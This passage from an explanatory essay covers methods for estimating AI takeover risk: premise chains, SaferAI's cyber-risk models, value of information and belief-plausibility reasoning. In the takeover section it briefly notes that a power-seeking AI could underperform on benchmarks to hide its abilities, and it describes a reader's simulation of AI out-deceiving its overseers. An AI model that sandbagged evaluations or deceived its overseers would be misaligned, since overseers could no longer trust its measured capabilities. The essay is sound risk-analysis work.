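The end of the chain contains a more serious mistake. The network gives disempowerment a probability of 20.8% and a 95% chance of leading to existential catastrophe. That implies a 19.8% chance of catastrophe, but the network lists 5%. The 5% is Carlsmith's total, while 20.8% is his running product after only three premises. The figure for disempowerment should have been 5.4%. The program labels each node with its listed probability, so a user could miss the inconsistency in the finished diagram. Recalculating every total from the tables would catch this kind of error.

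Missing probabilities cause another problem. Meyer has the program fill them in by assuming as little as possible, which means 50% for a yes-or-no proposition with no other information. Meyer calls such estimates conservative, but each 50% estimate halves the total probability of a premise chain, so an author who lists more steps without numbers gets a lower estimate of the risk.

The printed networks also use single probabilities, so they don't carry any uncertainty through to the final answer. Meyer designed the format so that distributions could replace those probabilities.

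### How well the extraction works

To get a standard for comparison, Meyer asked two people with experience in formal logic to separately extract a network by hand from a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen about how near-term AI could contribute to existential risk. They agreed almost completely about the main causes and how they connect, but their probabilities differed by up to 30 percentage points. One of the largest differences was in the probability of nuclear conflict if AI had compromised political decision-making. Each person took four to six hours, while the program took under two minutes.

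This test measures how well two people agree with each other. Meyer reports that the program also found the main causal chain in Carlsmith's argument and that its probabilities fell within the range of human readings, but gives no score for either. The thesis gives 70% to 80% accuracy as a level that would make the program useful, not as a measured result. Its section on adversarial testing likewise only proposes tests.

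According to Meyer, the first version extracted the structure and the probabilities together. About half of its nodes were subtly wrong, several arrows pointed backwards, the probabilities had no visible connection to the text, and repeated runs produced different structures. These failures led to the two-stage design. Its remaining weak points include unstated assumptions and words such as "significant", which can mean 10% in one place and 60% in another.

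Language models have improved a great deal since early 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes about structure. But they can't recover a probability that the author never settled on, and if two careful readers' estimates differ by 30 percentage points, the text may not contain one.

Automatic extraction helps with disagreements about the graph because it can produce a separate network for each author. To compare those networks, someone still has to decide whether two authors mean the same thing by "misaligned" or "disempowerment", the problem pile sorting was meant to address.

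Meyer also wanted to update the networks with live forecasts from prediction markets, but didn't build this part. A market question might be whether AGI will arrive by 2030, while a node in the network has no date and a different definition. Forecasting questions designed for a model may work better. Meyer cites a project by McCaslin and colleagues, who asked experts to build small networks out of questions that would change their views on AI risk. Those questions were about nine times as informative as standard ones from forecasting platforms.

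### SaferAI's models of cyber attacks

SaferAI's approach starts from the way engineers assess nuclear plants. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. **Choose scenarios.** Each one combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. The examples in the paper allow 560 combinations, and SaferAI modelled nine.
2. **Split each scenario into parts.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at every step, and the damage from a successful attack.
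3. **Estimate the risk without AI**, using past incidents and expert review.
4. **Pick a benchmark for each part**, meaning a standard set of tasks that shows how capable an AI system is.
5. **Ask experts how AI would change each part**, given the hardest benchmark task it can solve.
6. **Run a Monte Carlo simulation** to get a distribution for the total damage.

In an invented example, 50 criminal groups each make four attempts a year, for a total of 200. Each attempt has five steps, with success rates of 60%, 50%, 50%, 80% and 50%, which multiply to an overall success rate of 6%. Twelve attempts therefore succeed each year, and at $500,000 each they cause $6 million in damage. If AI raises two of the 50% steps to 75%, the overall success rate becomes 13.5% and the annual damage rises to $13.5 million.

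The middle of this calculation is a premise chain, with numbers from a panel of nine cybersecurity experts. The experts typically estimated how likely a criminal group would be to complete one step of an attack if it had an AI that could reliably solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. For each part of the chain, they gave estimates for several levels of difficulty, and SaferAI filled in the values between them.

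Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in that range. The experts then discussed their answers, superforecasters questioned their reasons, and the experts gave a second set of estimates. Murray and colleagues fitted a curve to each expert's answers for each part.

Each run of the simulation uses the curves of one randomly chosen expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about several steps stays pessimistic about all of them within a run. The same happens when a simulation of Froolow's survey keeps each respondent's answers together. But this simulation still draws each value independently from the expert's curves, so it leaves out any error that would affect several of one person's estimates at once.

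The panel took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for a single scenario, so SaferAI tested whether language models could replace it. The researchers gave a model five invented expert profiles, such as a specialist in simulated attacks, and averaged its answers. On one test, the answers followed the same trend as one of two groups of human experts. The model also gave similar answers whichever of two related benchmarks the researchers gave it. Such consistency is usually a good sign, but the answers could still be wrong.

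SaferAI also tested one of its human reviewers. The researchers replaced three of the twelve probabilities in a model with false values and made up reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and a subject with many past cases for comparison.

The panel made estimates for a ransomware attack on a small business. Expected damage rose with the AI's abilities. Uncertainty rose too, because the experts had seen what existing systems could do but had to guess about stronger ones. The results depended more on BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws, than on Cybench, which uses puzzles from hacking competitions.

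The model also shows where attacks most often fail. SaferAI measured this with the logarithm of each step's success rate, so a step that succeeds 25% of the time counts for twice as much as one that succeeds 50% of the time. Without AI, gaining higher privileges on a computer was a bigger obstacle than moving from it to the rest of the network. With the best AI systems of late 2025, moving to the rest of the network was the bigger obstacle. This measure differs from a step's share of the variance, because a step can be a serious obstacle but add nothing to the variance if everyone agrees on its probability.

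### From cyber attacks to takeover

Murray and colleagues believe their method could also cover loss of control, because that too involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm, but they haven't tested this. In 2026 a member of the team said SaferAI was taking a very different and more qualitative approach to loss of control.

Much of the cyber method would have to change to cover AI takeover. It starts with the risk from criminals who don't use AI, then estimates how much AI adds. As the paper acknowledges, there is no version of AI takeover without AI. There are also no past incidents to provide starting figures.

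The attackers would be AI systems themselves. A modeller could count the systems that might try to take power and the attempts each might make, but copies of one system probably share the same goals, so their attempts wouldn't be independent. Damage from cyber attacks adds up from year to year, but a permanent takeover can happen only once, so the model would need to estimate the probability of one over decades instead of an expected loss for the next twelve months.

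Benchmarks would be less informative too. They measure what an AI can do, which bears on Carlsmith's high-impact failure and disempowerment links. They reveal little about whether it would seek power, so the alignment difficulty link would need other evidence. An AI that wanted power would also have a reason to do badly on the tests. Murray and colleagues point out that hidden abilities would make every estimate based on benchmarks too low at once, and they expect this uncertainty to outweigh all the others in a model that included it.

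Finally, the cyber models make no allowance for routes that nobody thought of. Modellers usually do this with a "leak" term, a small probability that the outcome happens by some other path, but SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity. The method also captures uncertainty about average damage better than the chance of a rare, enormous loss, and SaferAI recommends modelling such losses separately. Both limitations matter more for takeover, because the known routes are speculative and the aim is to estimate the chance of a rare, enormous loss.

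### Small questions or one large one?

After SaferAI summarised its method online in 2026, a reader asked whether all this detail improved the estimate. The reader suspected that experts would give better estimates if they simply read a full description of a new AI system and said how much damage it would cause in a year.

The reader's main reason was that the parts of the model affect one another. More profitable attacks will attract more criminals, and businesses that lose more money will spend more on defence. In the invented example, the number of attempts stays at 200 even though AI more than doubles the success rate, which is unlikely. The model also leaves out possible government intervention and defenders' use of AI to find flaws in their own software. An expert who estimates the total can account for all of this, at least roughly. The reader still wanted experts to explain their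 forecasts, with explicit models where useful, so that others could check their reasoning.

SaferAI replied that the experts on its panel had found narrow questions easier to think about and agree on. The team cited studies from 1988 to 1996 in which people gave better estimates when researchers split the question into parts, though it wasn't sure those results applied here. It also wanted to know which steps contribute most to the risk, which a single total can't show. When experts estimate a total directly, each may also be imagining a different attack.

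The reader thought agreement on narrow questions was a poor argument for the method. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine. Using the organisers' formula then hides the disagreement without resolving it. SaferAI answered that some of the disagreement about totals comes from people interpreting the question differently, and that narrow questions help separate this from real differences of opinion. But it conceded that different interpretations might be useful, since averaging over them could cover more possibilities.

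By the end, the two sides agreed on a good deal. SaferAI accepted that its fixed number of attempts was a serious weakness, and that combining the separate estimates might lose any accuracy gained by asking narrow questions. Murray and colleagues had already described a similar trade-off, in which dividing a step further makes each question easier but risks leaving out some ways an attacker could succeed.

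The choice of question can change the answer about takeover by a factor of ten, as it did in Froolow's survey. Asking the same people both questions, and then why their answers differ, would help show which answer to trust.

SaferAI would like to use direct estimates in a similar way, to find where its detailed models of cyber attacks are unrealistic, but it hasn't had the time or money. Researchers can also later compare both kinds of estimate with the damage that cyber attacks actually caused, which they can't do for takeover. If one kind proved more accurate, that would be some reason to prefer it for takeover, although ransomware experts have seen most of the steps they estimate, while nobody has seen the last steps of a takeover.

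## Can the distribution guide decisions?

Someone placing a single bet on takeover needs only the mean of the distribution. The spread can matter to someone who could learn more before acting, or who must choose between measures that work in some scenarios but not others. Froolow thought the spread should matter a great deal to funders. But the spread of survey answers may not be the one a funder needs, and some critics think governments shouldn't use these probabilities at all.

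### Two strategies instead of one

Froolow advised funders to stop preparing for a middling risk and to prepare at least two strategies, one for a low-risk world and one for a high-risk world. In a high-risk world, people might give up much of the economic benefit of AGI to avoid losing control of it. In a low-risk world, they might treat AI as they treat natural pandemics, relying mostly on good behaviour and committing huge resources only if something goes wrong. Froolow also wanted funders to spend much more on finding out which world we live in, especially by studying the disempowerment link, and suggested that the answer could save trillions of dollars of unnecessary protection.

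In Froolow's analogy, someone buys a house in a neighbourhood where some of the wiring is faulty, and the estate agent puts the chance of a fire at 10% a year. Knowing only that, the owner might keep the exits clear and buy expensive insurance. Then a builder explains that the houses Smith wired have a 50% chance of fire each year, while the others have about 1%. The plan for a 10% risk now suits neither kind of owner, because the owner of a Smith house should sell it or replace the wiring at once, while the owner of any other house can save the money.

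For the average to be 10%, Smith must have wired about 18% of the houses. If a house had a fire in the first year, the chance that Smith wired it would rise to 92%, while after a year without a fire it would fall to 10%. If every house had a 10% risk, the owner would learn nothing about the following year from either outcome.

### What finding out is worth

The value of information is how much the expected result improves when someone can learn a fact before deciding. Suppose the owner will stay for one year and a fire would cost $200,000. Suppose also that rewiring costs $15,000 and reduces the risk of fire in a Smith house to 1%.

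| | Cost if Smith did the wiring | Cost if someone else did | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the wiring alone | $100,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Rewire | $17,000 | $17,000 | $17,000 |
| Find out, then choose | $17,000 | $2,000 | $4,800 |

Without more information, the owner should rewire. Finding out first who did the wiring lowers the expected cost by about $12,200, so the owner should pay at most that much for a reliable answer. An inspector who is right 80% of the time, whoever did the wiring, would be worth about $6,700. If rewiring cost $150,000, the owner would leave the wiring alone whoever had done it, so the information would be worth nothing.

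Information is valuable only if it could change a decision, and Froolow's essay gives a reason to think it often wouldn't. Froolow believed that many ways of reducing AI risk would be worth the money whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 100%. A funder considering one of those doesn't need to know how high the risk is. Knowing this matters more for measures that would be serious mistakes if the risk were low, such as giving up much of the benefit of AGI.

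The information also has to be available in time. The homeowner can ask who did the wiring, but nobody can look up whether people could stop a misaligned AI with substantial resources. Research on that question will probably sometimes be wrong, like the inspector, and the most conclusive test would be an attempted takeover, which would come too late for decisions about how to prevent it.

### What an intervention can change

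Ross, the reader who objected to the geometric mean of odds, questioned Froolow's advice using the three sets of urns described earlier, each with a 10% overall chance of a dangerous ball. Ross argued that the right way to split up a risk depends on which part of it an intervention can change.

Ross didn't calculate the effects of any interventions, so the two in the next table are invented. One halves the odds of drawing a dangerous ball from whichever urn is chosen. The other halves the chance of getting the more dangerous urn.

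| Urns | Risk after making the chosen urn safer | Risk after making the worse urn less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Half have 9.9% dangerous balls, half have 10.1% | 5.3% | 9.95% |
| Half have 1%, half have 19% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Nine in ten have 0.1%, one in ten has 99.1% | 9.9% | 5.05% |

With the urns in the last row, making the chosen urn safer barely reduces the overall risk. Most of the urns are already safe, and halving the odds in the dangerous one lowers its risk only from 99.1% to 98.2%. Making that urn less likely to be chosen removes about half of the overall risk. With the urns in the first row, the reverse is true. An intervention that halved the probability in every urn would lower the overall risk to 5% in each row, so the split wouldn't matter.

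Ross recommended splitting the risk according to things the intervention can't change, estimating the intervention's effect in each case, and then averaging. Froolow's simulation doesn't divide worlds this way, because each "world" is a combination of survey answers.

Ross gave an example in which the same survey answers could support very different decisions. Suppose a quarter of experts think there is almost no chance that alignment is hard, and the rest are almost certain that it is. This split might reflect uncertainty about a fixed technical fact, in which case further work on safety may achieve little. Or it might reflect uncertainty about who will be able to build AGI. If anyone can, many developers will have no alignment team and will fail, but if only well-funded developers can, they may find alignment easy. Work to keep AGI in the hands of developers with alignment teams could then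 be extremely valuable.

### A coin flip or an unknown fact

Another of Froolow's readers described two people who both put the chance of survival at 50%. The first thinks it depends on something like a coin flip in 2040. The second thinks alignment is either very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance, and has no idea which. The second person could learn a great deal from research, but the first couldn't use it to predict how the coin will land.

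A survey that accepts one number per question can't distinguish between different kinds of respondents who give the same answer. If all 42 of Froolow's respondents had answered 50% for every link, every run of the simulation would have produced 1.6%. The spread in the actual simulation comes from disagreement between respondents, so it is a rough guide to the value of research only if they disagree about things that research could settle.

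A better survey would ask people what probability they would give if a particular question were answered one way or the other. The Forecasting Research Institute did this to find the questions that would most change the views of concerned and sceptical forecasters.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) raise a more basic objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They think that a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify its reasons to those who disagree, and that nobody can justify these probabilities. They don't object to researchers or companies using such forecasts.

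One possible justification for a probability estimate is past experience. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from earlier accidents, but nothing similar to an AI takeover has happened. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think we can use animal extinctions or the industrial revolution to estimate how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A reliable theory can also support a probability estimate. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the frequency of large ones, and they can use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory of technology and politics. A premise chain doesn't provide one, because its arithmetic only combines the judgements that people put into it.

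That leaves the forecasters' judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, after months of trying to persuade one another, a quarter of the AI experts still put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower.

Track records may not show which forecasters to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. A good record therefore can't show whether someone who says 1% should have said one in a million.

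Splitting a small risk into links partly avoids this problem, because most of the links have probabilities well above 1%. Forecasters can also build a track record on questions similar to the timelines link, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful. But the later links are conditional on disasters that haven't happened, so nobody can score forecasts of them.

They recommend policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One of their readers replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a good policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high. This is a fair reply, since a policy chosen for a negligible risk could be far too weak for a large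 one.

Another reader pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a probability of doom doesn't measure. If people would almost certainly deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction from an asteroid is close to zero, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection programme. Scientists can calculate what the asteroid risk would be if nobody responded, but there is no such baseline for AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making a good product.

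Carlsmith's figure for high-impact failure already allows for people learning from smaller accidents, so his low total may depend partly on the safety work that a funder is deciding whether to support. This is a serious problem for using a premise chain to set a budget. Replacing his numbers with distributions doesn't help, because the funder needs one estimate with that work and another without it. Froolow's second essay came closer to this comparison by estimating how much each year of delay would improve the outcome.

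### What forecasters and modellers reply

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing mainly that people who refuse to give probabilities still rely on them. Anyone who recommends policies that suit "a range" of risk estimates must have some range in mind, and anyone who thinks restrictions would increase the risk must have some idea of how much.

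The reply gives an example of how two people can use numbers to find out why they disagree. One gives AI catastrophe a one-in-a-million chance, and the other gives it 10%. They consider a cyberattack in which AI helps shut down the US power grid for a day. The first person gives the attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would raise theirs only from 10% to 10.2%. The attack would be much stronger evidence to the first person, who doesn't expect it.

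Using numbers also makes it possible to spot a mistake in the example. If the attack has a 1% chance of happening, and would then have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing catastrophe, the overall risk is at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the first person's stated estimate. Nobody could have spotted this inconsistency if that person had only called the attack "unlikely" and catastrophe "extremely unlikely".

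Meyer, who used language models to turn written arguments into networks, similarly argues that an expert who calls something "highly likely" is already using a rough probability, and that writing it down lets other people challenge it. Meyer also stresses that the result is conditional on the model, so Carlsmith's figure means "5% if these premises describe the problem correctly". For some decisions, it may be enough to know whether a link is closer to 10% or 90%.

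Newer tools use models mainly to compare opinions. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents a tool that a team built at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, based on a tree of ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Users enter their own probabilities, see how sensitive the total probability is to each assumption, and compare their views with other people's.

These are good reasons to build models, but they don't show that the final number is reliable enough to base policy on. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) appeared just over a year after Robins published an estimate of 3.38%. A government that planned to act once this estimate passed 10% would have changed its policy mainly because Robins had changed methods. Readers can see this only because Robins explained the calculation.

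### Cowen's demand for a mathematical model

Some sceptics have asked for more modelling. The economist Tyler Cowen discussed AI risk on the EconTalk podcast in May 2023. According to the episode's description, he thinks the people who fear AI will destroy humanity need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state more power (Cowen, 2023, *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*). *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes from the interview, in which Cowen said he had asked well-informed people for a model of how the world is supposed to end, and drew a comparison with COVID and climate change. As far as he could tell, nobody had built one.

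The MTAIR team published its version of Carlsmith's chain three months later, and a team member argued that this version could plausibly meet the challenge. It goes through the steps to catastrophe in order. Technical models could supply some of the inputs, while questions about politics and conflict would need expert judgement, as in forecasts of a war over Taiwan. The team member added that COVID models also combined equations for how infection spreads with less certain assumptions about how the public would respond.

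The chain partly meets Cowen's demand because its assumptions are explicit enough for critics to dispute. But its inputs are mostly opinions, whereas an epidemiologist can estimate an infection rate from recorded cases. The epidemiologist can also check a model's predictions against next month's cases, while nothing that happens next month could show that the chain's 5% estimate was wrong.

In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the challenge, one reader doubted that anyone could build the kind of model Cowen wanted. The reader argued that ten million years ago, no trend in the data would have shown that the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, and the sloth would have won a fight. Another reader built a simple simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI becomes better at deceiving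 people than they are at overseeing it. This second reader sent the simulation to Cowen, who reportedly agreed that it was cool but not evidence.

### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a May 2026 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes giving policymakers more than a probability. Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, and that a single probability does not distinguish between the two.

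Lohn's example is a six-sided die with three sides visible. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three could be anything. The method works as follows:

1. Measure the evidence for a star. One side of the six definitely has one, so this is 1/6.
2. Measure the evidence against a star. Two sides definitely don't have one, so this is 2/6.
3. Count the rest, 3/6, as ignorance.
4. Report the evidence for a star as the "Belief", which is 17%.
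5. Add the ignorance to get the "Plausibility", which is 67%.

The usual probability ignores the unseen sides. One of the three visible sides has a star, so it is 33%.

An expert who gives catastrophe a 25% probability could have a lot of evidence or almost none. If the evidence is 25% for and 75% against, with no ignorance, the Plausibility is also 25%. If the evidence is 0.1% for and 0.3% against, with 99.6% ignorance, the probability is still 25%, but the Plausibility is 99.7%.

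The method extends easily to a premise chain if the evidence for each link is independent, though Lohn doesn't apply it to one. The evidence establishes the whole chain only if it establishes every link, so the chain's Belief is the product of the links' Beliefs. Its Plausibility is likewise the product of the links' Plausibilities, because the chain remains plausible only if the evidence rules out none of the links.

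The next table does this with Carlsmith's figures, using Lohn's method of allowing for an expert's limited knowledge. The figures are assumed to be 50% reliable, which is an invented value. Half the weight on each premise therefore goes to ignorance, and the other half is split between true and false according to Carlsmith's probability.

| Link | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility |
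|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 32.5% | 17.5% | 50% | 82.5% |
| Incentives | 40% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| High-impact failure | 32.5% | 17.5% | 50% | 82.5% |
| Disempowerment | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Catastrophe | 47.5% | 2.5% | 50% | 97.5% |
| **Whole chain** | **0.08%** | **70.7%** | **29.2%** | **29.3%** |

The chain's Belief is 0.08% and its Plausibility is 29.3%, and Carlsmith's estimate of 5.1% lies between them. Adding a seventh link that nobody knows anything about would reduce the Belief to zero but leave the Plausibility unchanged. In an ordinary chain, an author who assigned that link a probability of 50% would halve the estimated risk. Reporting the Plausibility therefore keeps an author from making catastrophe look unlikely just by adding speculative steps.

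The result still depends on whether the modeller multiplies the probabilities before or after setting the uncertainty aside. Ignoring the uncertainty in each premise and then multiplying gives Carlsmith's 5.1%, while multiplying first and then ignoring the uncertainty in the whole chain gives about 0.1%.

The results also depend on how the modeller combines experts' estimates. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, and both treat the remaining probability as evidence against it. Multiplying their figures gives 3% where both support catastrophe, 68% where both oppose it, and 29% where they conflict. Dempster's rule, a standard method, discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives a Belief of 4.2%. Yager's rule, another standard method, counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. If the experts instead treat the remaining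 probability as ignorance, both rules give a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%.

Lohn acknowledges that these methods can give varied and strange results and that experts have had more practice at estimating probabilities. The main aim is to communicate uncertainty better, so policymakers should keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

The answers wouldn't determine how much to spend. A measure might be worth its cost at a risk of 1% but not at 0.05%, and both figures could fall between the Belief and the Plausibility. Policymakers would see every poorly understood danger as urgent if they relied only on Plausibility, and would ignore nearly all of them if they relied only on Belief.

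Lohn's extra questions could, however, separate the two people who both put the chance of survival at 50%. The one who expects a coin flip would report 50% for survival, 50% against and no ignorance. The one who doesn't know whether alignment is easy or hard could report 1% for, 1% against and 98% ignorance. A funder could then see that research might change the answer.
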